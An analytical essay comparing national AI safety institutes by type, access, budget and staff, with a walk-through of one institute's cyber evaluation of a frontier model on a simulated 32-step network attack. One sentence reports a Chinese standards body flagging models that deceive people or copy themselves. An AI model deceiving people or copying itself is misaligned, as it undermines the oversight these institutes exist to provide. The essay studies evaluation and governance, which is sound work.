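# Measuring and comparing the capacity of national AI safety institutes

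## What AI safety institutes do and what their capacity could mean

An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed body that tests advanced AI models or does technical work on their risks, whatever its official name. The oldest date from November 2023. The institutes work mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies build these models, and governments can rarely examine them in depth without the companies' help. The institutes differ widely in funding, staff, computing power, access to models, published work and legal standing, so it is hard to tell whether two of them could do the same job.

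### From Bletchley Park to the Network

The first two institutes were announced around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute a week before the summit. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), described it to a House of Lords committee as a more permanent form of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team the government had announced that April. During the summit, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced an American institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Both institutes have since changed their names and appear below as UK AISI and the US center.

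The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out three functions for the institute: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and the public. The institute would not regulate, certify any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. An evaluation in this setting is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, and it does not produce a pass or fail result.

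Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. On 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which said they aimed to form an international network and make their technical methods compatible. The Network began work in San Francisco that November with nine countries and the EU. The founders included Kenya, which had not backed the Seoul statement, but not Germany or Italy, which had. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned common testing practices, possibly including joint tests, and some sharing of members' domestic results. Neither founding text contains a measure of what a member must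 be able to do.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 UK AISI tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, could attack computer networks. The published result and the institute's earlier accounts of its methods together show the stages of an evaluation.

Testing begins with choosing a model. UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), wrote three months after its founding that it lacked the capacity to test every released model. It chose models by estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used to train a model and how widely people would be able to use it.

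Testers also need access to the model itself. Anyone can use a released model through its public interface, but its safeguards may refuse the requests needed to test for dangerous capabilities. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) therefore asked developers for a version of the model not trained to refuse requests, the ability to switch other safeguards on and off, the ability to train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's own testers. Companies have granted access by agreement, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its own agreements as voluntary. Testers with pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its public release, have to meet a deadline. To save time, UK AISI prepares its experiments and a draft of the report before it receives the model.

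The choice of tasks depends on what the testers want to know. The Network, renamed in December 2025 and now abbreviated NAAIMES, published its first guidance on this in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define the skill precisely, to state what they leave out, and to avoid tasks so easy or so hard that all models score alike. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the French institute would first identify the decision the test should inform and the results that would change it. For Mythos Preview, UK AISI used two kinds of task. In "capture the flag" challenges, the model had to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden item. The larger task, The Last Ones, simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance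 to complete takeover, which the institute estimated would take people 20 hours.

A single attempt proves little, because a model can succeed once and fail the next time. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model had ten attempts at The Last Ones, each limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Testers also adjust prompts, settings and software tools to bring out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation. Too little elicitation makes a capable model look weak. Making these adjustments on the test tasks themselves can make a model look stronger than it is, so the institute uses separate tasks for practice and testing.

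Scoring was fairly simple in this case because the testers could count completed steps. For open-ended questions, which are harder to score, UK AISI has a language model grade the answers against criteria written by experts, and checks the grader against human scores. In the simulated attack, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Performance was still rising at the 100-million-token limit, so these results partly reflect how much computing power the institute chose to use. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm, so UK AISI did not claim that the model could attack a well-defended system.

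When an institute tests an unreleased model, it aims to report its findings to the developer before release. The developer may strengthen its safeguards in response, but it still decides whether to release the model. Findings also go to ministers and officials. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the uses of the findings include policy decisions and the recipients include national security bodies and foreign governments.

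Finally, an institute must decide what to make public. UK AISI announced in 2024 that it would publish only some of its results, to protect company secrets and national security, and would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. The Canadian institute has since argued for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, with exceptions for material such as questions about weapons and techniques for breaking safeguards. The exceptions are partly to prevent misuse and partly because later models could be trained on published questions, and their high scores would then mean little.

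### Five things to measure

These stages leave evidence that an outsider could in principle count, and it forms a chain of five links. Resources are an institute's money, people and computing power. Access covers which models it may test, when, and how much of each model it may use. Activity is the testing and research it carries out. Published output is the part of that work that others can read. Effect on decisions is whatever a developer, a minister or another government does differently because of the work.

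An institute's resources, activity and published output do not reliably show how much it influences decisions. For example, two institutes might have equal budgets, equally many engineers and the same computers. A developer gives the first institute a new model without safeguards a month before release. During that month, the institute finds that users could get past the planned safeguards and obtain help with an attack on a power grid. It tells the developer, who fixes the weakness, but publishes nothing because a description would help attackers. The second institute gets no early access. In the same month, it runs automatic question sets on ten released models and publishes ten reports, but nobody acts on them. With the same resources, the second institute tested more models and published more reports, but only the first changed a decision.

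The example is invented, but real institutes also do work that they don't publish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has said that it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material, so a count of its reports will understate its testing by an amount that outsiders cannot know. An institute's effect on decisions is even harder to observe. NIST has credited research and evaluations by the US center, in partnership with UK AISI, with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies described the improvements themselves, which is better evidence than an agency's word alone. However, all the parties benefit from reporting that their cooperation succeeded, and nobody can know what the companies would have fixed without help.

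Capacity here means what an institute can do, as distinct from what its government funds, asks or permits it to do. None of the five links is the same thing as capacity. A budget is a reason to expect capacity, and a sound test report is evidence that an institute had it on one occasion, for one kind of risk. Some capacity may leave no trace in published work. Engineers who know how to test a frontier model for hacking skills will produce no such test if their government assigns them other work or if no developer gives them access to a model.

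Figures from two institutes are comparable if the same figure means the same thing at both. In the scheme that UK AISI described in October 2024, the lightest tests run automatically and take a few days, while the most demanding involve subject experts, sometimes include trials with human participants, and can take several weeks. A count of completed evaluations could treat each of these as one evaluation. Test scores raise a similar difficulty. An institute that allowed 10 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones instead of 100 million would probably report fewer than 22 steps for Mythos Preview, but the lower score would not be evidence that its engineers were worse.

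Common rules only partly solve this problem. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators always apply the same scoring criteria to the models they compare, but accepts different prompts and settings when the aim is to find each model's best performance. An institute may therefore have a good scientific reason to run a test in a way that makes its result hard to compare with another institute's.

### Who wants the comparison

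Legislators set these institutes' budgets and have little besides comparisons with other countries to help them decide what a testing body should cost. In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers urged Congress to give the US center a legal basis and resources. CSIS reports that one of their arguments was that other nations were establishing their own institutes. This argument is based only on whether other countries have institutes, so a member of Congress persuaded by it would still need to know what those institutes spend and what they can do with the money.

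Other governments have to decide whose tests to trust. At Bletchley Park, the participating governments planned to share results, where they safely could, with countries where a model would be available. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site, warned that not all countries have the money and expertise to evaluate the latest systems. Those that do not may have to rely on a foreign institute's report, and its value depends on what that institute was able to do. Established institutes also need to be able to trust each other's work if cooperation is to save them effort. In May 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on evaluation practice and share research findings.

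Governments could also use a comparison in international negotiations. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from Bletchley Park, presents the new British institute as the country's "contribution" to the common effort. The other governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", but no amount was specified. If states come to accept an institute as a national contribution, they will want to know whether a small office that writes guidance counts for as much as a laboratory that tests unreleased models. Each government will probably favour the measure on which it does best. NIST (2026) wrote that the US center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

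There are six main views on what to compare when measuring the capacity of AI safety institutes. The first is that institutes should be sorted by type before they are compared, because they range from testing laboratories to a regulator such as the EU's AI Office. The second starts with money and staff, on the ground that an institute can do nothing without them. The third looks at access, and its supporters argue that a tester can find only what a developer lets it see. The fourth looks at published tests, which outside experts can read and check. The fifth compares the results of several institutes testing the same model, which would remove one large source of difference between their results and expose the differences in method. The sixth looks at authority and independence, meaning whether an institute can obtain a model and report bad news about it when a company or a minister would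 prefer that it didn't.

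## The case for sorting institutes by type before comparing them

Some AI safety institutes test models themselves, while others mainly fund research, coordinate other agencies or enforce a law. A single ranking needs a common measure, such as the number of models tested, and institutes that mainly do other work will score badly on it however well they do that work.

### The first wave and the bodies outside it

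In October 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published an early typology, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). It counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something like one. It grouped the British, American and Japanese bodies as a "first wave" because they shared basic features and had all been influenced by the British process that led to the Bletchley Park summit. A first-wave institute is part of the government, centres on technical work and focuses on the safety of advanced AI. An institute fits the model poorly if it is responsible for everything its government does about AI, has a complex bureaucracy or has the power to regulate. The definition was meant to help governments planning an institute, which the variety of models could confuse, and the Network, which might struggle to decide whom to admit.

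The other four bodies fell outside the first wave for different reasons. The EU's AI Office has a unit for AI safety, treats evaluating general-purpose models as a core activity and represents the EU in the Network. But it also regulates the AI market across the EU, so Araujo and colleagues class it as a contemporary of the first wave but a distinct kind of body. France had given innovation a higher priority than the first-wave countries had. Araujo and colleagues thought it might begin a second wave that put more emphasis on the benefits of AI and could appeal to developing countries. Canada and Singapore looked similar to the first wave, with no known difference in kind, but by 2024 they had published too little for anyone to be sure.

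The first-wave institutes also differed from one another. By October 2024, only the UK had published substantial work on specific evaluations. The US center had the most detailed plans. The Japanese institute had announced that it would not do research and development, and it planned to use evaluations from institutes abroad. Araujo and colleagues called the British and American bodies "upstream" in the production of evaluations and the Japanese one "downstream", and they expected the EU and Canada to be downstream too. This distinction is more useful for comparing capacity than grouping institutes by wave, because two bodies can both be governmental, technical and without regulatory powers while one builds tests and the other adopts them.

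*The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, which Kore and Dhawan wrote after the Paris summit of February 2025, instead sorts by maturity into fully operational institutes, institutes announced or still in development, and Network members without an institute. It uses "second wave" for institutes that came later, including those of Canada, India, Germany, Brazil and Israel, whereas Araujo and colleagues had used the term for institutes with a different purpose. Canada's institute is therefore a possible relative of the first wave in Araujo and colleagues' scheme and a member of the second wave in Kore and Dhawan's, although the schemes do not conflict on any fact about it. Kore and Dhawan's article also needs some caution, because it cites CSIS for four joint Network projects, but the CSIS paper came out before the Network's first meeting and describes none of them.

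It is sensible to filter institutes by maturity first, since nobody can measure the capacity of one that has been announced but not set up. The main problem remains that a fully operational institute can be a laboratory, a funder or a regulator.

In late 2024, CSIS used public statements by institutes and officials to list nine functions, ranging from technical research and testing to investigating breaches of domestic rules. Most members of the Network planned to concentrate on the same seven, and only the EU had a regulatory role. The list mostly records intentions, so this overlap doesn't establish that the members do the same things and have little need to be sorted by type. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the EU were still hiring staff and setting priorities at the time, and Araujo and colleagues had already found that institutes with similar plans had done very different amounts of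 testing. CSIS also noted that some institutes were inside government agencies and others inside research organizations, and suggested that the host could affect what each institute was good at.

### The main types and who belongs to them

UK AISI is the clearest example of an in-house government laboratory. In 2024 it sat directly inside a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It employs its own testers and gives away its evaluation software, Inspect. It was not established by an act of Parliament, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, treats as a threat to its resilience because ministers have already changed its scope by political decision.

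The US center also tests models, but it is part of NIST, the standards agency. In May 2026 the center, then called CAISI, announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and specialists from elsewhere in the government could take part in the testing.

The US center also works on standards and guidance because it is housed in NIST, which was publishing guidance on AI risk before the center existed. Japan adjusted its own guidelines for business to fit NIST's framework. The British government has largely left standards to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. A count of standards documents would therefore favour the US center and miss British work done by another organisation.

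Japan's institute began as a coordinating secretariat. It belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which is under the economy ministry. According to its founding description, it is a hub that gathers information from industry and universities and encourages companies to work together. It also surveys evaluation methods and helps write guidelines. A secretariat like this can be competent without running a laboratory, but it needs to know which foreign tests are sound and to persuade Japanese companies to use them.

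Canada is the usual example of a research-funding program, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the bodies above. *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an online list, links the Canadian institute to CIFAR, a research organization, and to research networks on AI safety in the legal system and on linguistic equality, but the list is anonymous and a weak source for these details.

In two countries, a university or research institute hosts the AI safety institute. Singapore set up its Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 and designated it the national AI safety institute in May 2024. CSIS credits Singapore with Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing language models. South Korea placed its institute in the government-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. The safety institute's director, Myuhng-Joo Kim, compared it to a sherpa and said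 it was not a regulator (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding to advance AI innovation and safety*, 2026). The institute also does its own technical work. At a first joint workshop with its Japanese counterpart in October 2026, attended by 30 participants, the Korean side presented its policy research, model evaluation and "red-teaming", or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (春夏冬, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, 2026).

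France has built on existing organizations. In May 2024 the national measurement laboratory, LNE, and the computer science institute Inria announced a joint program to develop tests for general-purpose models. According to the anonymous list, France created a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in January 2025, and LNE takes part in its evaluations. The staff of a federation like this are hard to count because its engineers may remain employees of LNE or Inria, and an outsider who looks only at the central office will find almost nobody. Iyer (2024) reported in *From Safety to Innovation* that India held public consultations on an institute in 2024, and the list dates the official announcement to January 2025. The Indian institute's staff would be just as hard to count if it spread its work over existing universities and laboratories.

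The EU AI Office is the only regulator in the group. It can demand information from the companies that supply models and penalize those that break the EU's AI Act. Its safety unit has much the same tasks as an institute elsewhere, so comparing that unit alone might be fair, but it would leave out the capacity the unit gains from being part of a regulator.

This table summarizes the eight bodies. The last column gives the evidence on whether each one tests frontier models itself, because the types differ most on this.

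| Body | Host and legal form | Main functions | Evidence of its own frontier testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Part of a ministry (2024); no founding statute | Testing, safety research, grants | Strong; includes unreleased models |
| US center | Unit of NIST, Department of Commerce | Testing, guidance, standards | Strong; more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Japan | Unit of a public agency under the economy ministry | Coordination, guidelines, surveys of methods | Weak in 2024; a 2026 draft plan proposed a larger role |
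| Canada | Federal institute; reported link to CIFAR | Research funding, advice to the minister | Government request in 2026 to examine an OpenAI model |
| Singapore | University centre with a government designation | Research, testing tools | Indirect; a public testing toolkit |
| South Korea | Unit of a government-funded research institute | Research, evaluation, policy studies | Some; evaluation and red-teaming, models not named |
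| France | Federation of existing public bodies | Evaluation and test methods | Program for general-purpose models (2024) |
| EU AI Office | Regulator within the European Commission | Enforcement, codes of practice, evaluation | Evaluation among its core tasks (2024) |

Membership of the Network does not reliably show whether a country has an institute. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* describes the Network as a coalition of AI safety institutions and counts Australia and Kenya among them, but in late 2024 neither government had clearly said whether it would establish one. Australia has since established an institute. The anonymous list dates it to November 2025 and calls it early-stage. UK AISI's agreement with it in May 2026 is better evidence than the list that it exists. Kenya joined without an institute, so its contribution to the Network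 cannot be measured as if it had one.

China was outside the Network at its launch. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues doubted that the Chinese AI Safety Network, a grouping of several Chinese organizations, was an equivalent body. It appeared to have little government involvement and had no website in Chinese. They could not tell whether the projects on its English site were its own or work its members would have done anyway. An official Chinese standards committee, TC260, had nevertheless published technical guidance for testing the output of generative AI. In it, the committee told companies to watch for long-term risks such as models that deceive people or copy themselves. A search for a Chinese "institute" would miss this work because a standards body did it.

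### Canada and the UK as testers and as funders

In October 2026 the British and Canadian governments renewed a partnership between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says it combines Canada's strengths in AI research with British expertise in testing and evaluation. The governments describe their institutes as different and complementary, so how the two compare depends heavily on whether the comparison uses research or testing and evaluation.

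Judging by the public evidence, Canada is far behind as a tester. In April 2026, when UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met Anthropic. His statement in Global News' *Canada's AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is 'responsible'* (2026) described "constructive, ongoing discussions" rather than a test.

OpenAI had banned a user without alerting the police, and the user later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Canadian government then said in March that Solomon would ask the country's institute to examine OpenAI's model. By 10 April the institute had access to all of the company's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). "Protocols" could mean the company's rules for dealing with dangerous users, so Canadian engineers may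 not have had the kind of access to a model that UK AISI asks for.

The comparison is less clear if the British and Canadian institutes are judged as research funders. The relevant evidence would then be how much money reaches outside researchers, what they discover and whether anyone uses it. UK AISI's score on Mythos Preview would be irrelevant. UK AISI funds outside research through a grant program, and ARIA, a separate British agency, runs a safety research program called Safeguarded AI. Leaving out ARIA's money would understate British funding, but including it would mean no longer comparing two institutes. Total budgets do not help much, because UK AISI's also pays for its testers. Canada might still come second as a funder, but the large gap between the two institutes as testers is not evidence of that. A single score combining testing and funding would hide how the institutes compare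 on each.

The example also shows the risk of choosing the measure after looking at the results. An official who wanted Canada to look strong could classify its institute as a research funder to avoid having its testing compared. The typology is fair only if each institute's type is decided before anyone compares the figures, based on its stated purpose or how it spends its money.

### Specialization and dependence on partners

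The case for sorting institutes by type is stronger if institutes ought to differ. A test of whether a model can help someone attack a computer network gives much the same information in Ottawa as in Tokyo, so if ten institutes each run general tests of the same models, the later tests may add little. Araujo and colleagues therefore suggested that countries could specialize. Japan and the Netherlands, which are important in the computer chip supply chain, could work on the governance of computing power. The UK and Canada could use their researchers to advance the science, and the EU and Brazil could focus on regulation. Smaller countries might share a regional institute.

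CSIS reached a similar position, but in late 2024 it thought assigning tasks was premature because most institutes were only months old. It suggested that more mature institutes, such as those of the US, the UK and Singapore, take on more responsibility for the time being while newer members contribute in narrower ways. In such a network, an institute without a testing laboratory might be doing what its partners need. Ranking institutes by number of tests would place it low for avoiding duplication, and might encourage its government to build a small, redundant laboratory to move up.

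The objection is that a country that relies on a partner's tests has no capacity of its own if the partner stops sharing. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, shows how little the partner may be willing to share even while it is cooperating. She sorts information by whether it could reveal company secrets and whether a leak could advance dangerous capabilities. She proposes that the British and American institutes share evaluation standards and software such as Inspect with the Network by default, and decide case by case about detailed test methods and about results for models already on the market. They would not share results for unreleased models, or access to those models, with the Network by default, though they might share them with particular allies.

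Her reasons are that companies could withhold information from an institute that shared it too freely, and that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. She was proposing this arrangement, not describing what the two institutes did. Under it, a dependent country would receive testing tools more easily than the findings it might need most urgently, such as a warning about a model that its hospitals and banks will face next month.

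Events in 2026 made the objection more concrete. In June, the American administration stopped the US center from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that American withdrawal from joint testing has made the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". Britain also depends on others, because most of the models it wants to test are American. After reports that the White House had restricted British access to new models, the UK's AI minister had to confirm that the country would keep its access, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

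Supporters of specialization have some good replies. A national laboratory does not guarantee independence, because it still needs a model to test, and a small country might spend heavily on engineers without gaining any more access. Partners can also share information without going through the whole Network. The renewed agreement between Britain and Canada provides for sending sensitive reports through the channels of Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries. Some of what partners share cannot be taken back. An institute that has learned to use Inspect will still have the software and the skill if British cooperation ends, and it can keep testing any publicly available model.

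These replies work for shared methods but not for shared conclusions. Another country's capacity includes its ability to check a British report, but not the report itself, however useful that may be. One could ask each institute what it would still be able to test a month after its main partner stopped sharing. An institute that had copied methods and trained its own staff could name some tests, unlike one that had only received summaries.

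Some duplication is also worth keeping for scientific reasons. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" in which every institute relies on the same methods and nobody notices their faults. Araujo and colleagues similarly say overlapping institutions can provide extra lines of defence. So specialization probably makes most sense for expensive work, such as tests that need secret information about weapons, while several institutes should remain able to repeat the more ordinary tests.

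### Bodies that fit two types or have changed type

Sorting institutes by type is useful only if most of them stay in their category long enough to be compared, and several have changed category since 2024.

Japan is moving its institute towards testing. A draft revision of its national AI plan, published on 19 June 2026, proposed a larger role for the institute in evaluating advanced models, according to Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026). The cabinet adopted revised guidelines in July. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* reports that they call for a significantly stronger institute, built up in cooperation with foreign agencies and AI companies. The guidelines also warn against excessive reliance on particular countries or companies for AI. Japan's institute may soon need to be compared with other testers,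 but the evidence so far concerns the government's plans rather than the institute's capacity.

Canada's institute mainly funds research, but it now fits two categories because its minister has asked it to examine a company's model. The EU AI Office has fit two from the beginning. The label "laboratory" covers UK AISI's best-known work, testing models, but not the grants it makes or the software it supplies to other institutes.

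The US center shows that a body's position can also change while its work stays much the same. It remains part of the Department of Commerce under its newest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites the news site The Information. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) reported, citing two former officials, that the administration had asked staff to report there informally. An analyst who sorted bodies by legal host would miss this change and still classify the center as a standards agency, while one who sorted by who directs the work might have to reclassify it.

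An institute's type can result from low capacity, which is the hardest problem for the typology. Araujo and colleagues expected the EU and Canada to stay downstream in evaluations because of their resources, talent and access to leading companies. If they were right, the "downstream" category partly reflected what institutes were unable to do. An institute that had the engineers to build its own tests but chose to coordinate instead would be in the same category as one that had no choice. Comparing institutes only within types would then miss the difference in capacity between types.

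Applying the types to tasks is therefore safer than applying them to whole institutes. Canada can appear in a comparison of research funders and again, with a much weaker record, in a comparison of testers. The EU's safety unit can appear among the testers without anyone deciding whether the AI Office counts as an AI safety institute. An empty entry would then need an explanation of whether the government never assigned the task, the institute lacks the people or access to do it, or the institute does the work but publishes nothing.

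## The case for counting money and staff

Every AI safety institute spends money and employs people, whether it tests models, funds research or enforces a law, so budgets and staff numbers can be used to compare institutes that do different work. Supporters of this measure claim that a poor institute can do very little, however good its engineers are. This claim doesn't require every rich institute to be a good one.

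### Why start with resources

An institute needs paid engineers to make much use of early access to a model. American budget documents allow a rough estimate of how tightly money limits an institute's size. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* includes 34 planned new posts at the US center, with an average salary of about $146,000. Benefits would add about 37 percent, so each post would cost roughly $199,000 a year. Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. At these rates, that would pay for about 50 people and leave nothing for computers, contracts or travel. The AI Security Institute reported on its website in June 2026 that it had more than 100 technical staff, which is more than the US center could have hired at these rates from its own appropriation.

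Budgets are also harder to manipulate than counts of work. An institute can turn one evaluation into three by publishing the results separately, but it cannot increase its own budget. Financial figures also remain available when an institute's work becomes secret. After the American administration stopped the US center from publishing its assessments in June 2026, the center's appropriation remained public, but a count of new reports could no longer show whether the center was active. Transformer reported in July, citing two sources familiar with the center, that it was still testing frontier models.

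Budgets also show how much a government wants the work done, because governments set them. The US center received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. During the same period, companies released many more capable models, and NIST told Congress that demands on the center were "rapidly expanding". A flat budget despite growing work is evidence about the government's priorities that the center's test reports can't provide.

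NIST expects money to affect output. It forecast that the center would publish eight rapid testing reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase it requested, and four without it. By 2029 the figures would be twelve and five. An agency asking for money has a reason to make such a forecast, and the reports have since stopped, so the forecast is evidence only of what NIST expected.

### Who argues for more money

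In the US, the debate over resources has mostly been about whether the center needs two or ten times its present budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored H.R. 9363, which would give the center a basis in law and $20 million a year. At a House hearing in July 2026, he said it would really need closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that the center could use more resources for recruitment, since people who can test advanced models can easily earn more at private companies. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had already said that she would have supported an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million.

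FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered that amendment and then withdrew it, saying it wasn't possible to know exactly what the center would need. But according to Transformer, a House rule blocked amendments like it before anyone formally introduced them, because the appropriations committee had set a ceiling of $20 million. Either way, the bill kept the lower figure. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, that would authorize $100 million, but they had not introduced it by July. An authorization permits spending, but Congress still has to appropriate the money separately. Neither $20 million nor $100 million therefore belongs in a comparison of actual budgets.

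Outside Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations wrote to the leaders of the House appropriations committee in April to ask for more than the $55 million that Congress had provided for NIST's AI work and the $10 million for the center within it (ARI, 2026). The other organizations included Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and several AI safety groups. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. In Britain, the trade association techUK asked for more funding for UK AISI before the October 2026 Budget and counted the result as a "welcome win" in its *Budget Bytes*.

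Nearly all of these people argue that an institute needs more money to do its job, but that does not mean its budget measures how well it can do that job. Obernolte's reason for withdrawing his amendment illustrates this, if FedScoop's account is right. If the sponsor of the bill cannot say what the center needs, then $100 million is a judgment about the right scale rather than the price of a known amount of testing. Supporters of counting resources can accept this, because their argument depends only on a severe shortage making the work impossible.

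### The latest figures

The best source for the UK is DSIT (2025), a table of research budgets from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which UK AISI is part of. The best source for the US is the text of the fiscal 2026 spending agreement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The table below leaves out money that either government has only proposed, as well as the new UK money from October 2026, which covers an unclear period. "Missing" means only that the table has no verified figure, though some of these governments may have published one. In those rows, the fourth column lists what a figure would have to specify to be comparable.

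| Body | Amount and period | Annual average | What it includes, or would have to specify | Staff | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £240m, April 2026 to March 2030 | £60m | Planned research budget to maintain current operations | Total missing; technical: 100+ | Money: October 2025, DSIT; staff: June 2026, AI Security Institute |
| US center | Up to $10m, fiscal 2026 | $10m | Appropriation for the center; excludes a government loan | Total and technical missing | January 2026, Federal Budget IQ |
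| Japan | Missing | Missing | Whether it covers staff and services from the host agency | Missing | Missing |
| Canada | Missing | Missing | How much goes to outside researchers | Missing | Missing |
| Singapore | Missing | Missing | Whether it covers the whole university centre | Missing | Missing |
| South Korea | Missing | Missing | Whether it covers services from the host institute | Missing | Missing |
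| Australia | Missing | Missing | Whether it covers set-up costs | Missing | Missing |
| France | Missing | Missing | Whether it covers engineers employed by LNE and Inria | Missing | Missing |
| EU AI Office | Missing | Missing | Whether it covers the safety unit or the whole regulator | Missing | Missing |

Japan's planned expansion does not fill its row, because a plan is neither a budget nor a number of filled posts.

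Even the British row needs explanation. DSIT planned £66 million for UK AISI in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years. British financial years begin in April, so the lower figure already applied in June 2026, when the institute's website still gave £66 million per financial year. DSIT therefore planned to cut the budget by about 9 percent in cash and then hold it flat for three years, while inflation reduced what it could buy. DSIT also warned that its figures were a guide and might not match what it spent, because it might move money between years or programs.

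The October 2026 Budget adds to UK AISI's funding, but the size of the annual increase is unclear. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promises UK AISI an additional £120 million without stating a period, although it specifies three years for the £23 million promised to another body, the AI Economics Institute. techUK repeated the £120 million figure in November, also without a period. If the money covers three years, UK AISI's budget would average £100 million a year, but if the government spends it all in one year, that year's budget would be £180 million. It would be a guess to assume that the AI Economics Institute's three years also apply to UK AISI. Anyone updating the comparison can look for the period in the full Budget document, HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), or in DSIT's next allocations.

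The American figure is a ceiling, because the agreement for fiscal 2026 provides "up to" $10 million for the center, within "no less than" $55 million for NIST's work on AI. Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the center can use over two years. The loan can pay for work just as an appropriation can, but if the center has to repay it from later budgets, part of the extra $5 million a year will reduce what it can spend later.

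For fiscal 2027, NIST asked Congress for $27 million for the center, $16 million more than its existing base of $11 million. But *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation by two NIST officials, gave the total as $28 million. The extra $1 million is probably for inflation. NIST requested $73 million for all its AI work, up $17 million from $56 million in fiscal 2026. In the formal request, NIST set aside about $1 million of that increase for rising costs and counted only the remaining $16 million as an increase for the center. In the presentation, the officials appear to have added the whole $17 million to the center's $11 million.

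Congress was still considering the request in June. In November 2026 the Associated Press still put the center's allocation at $10 million a year.

### How many times larger is the British budget?

Published estimates of the funding gap between UK AISI and the US center vary widely even though they rely on much the same facts. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that UK AISI had "almost six times" the US center's funding. In November, the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) put the center's budget at "about one-eighth" of the British one. A reader who saw both could conclude that the gap had grown by a third in four months.

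Calculating the ratio shows that this need not be true. The first step is to convert pounds into dollars. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million into $161 million in October 2026, which implies a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At $1.34, the £66 million planned for 2025/26 is worth $88.4 million, and the £60 million planned for each later year is worth $80.4 million. These amounts can then be divided by any of several American figures.

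| American figure | What it is | £66m is larger by a factor of | £60m is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | Ceiling for the center, fiscal 2026 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| $11m | Center's base in the fiscal 2027 request | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| $15m | $10m plus half of the loan | 5.9 | 5.4 |
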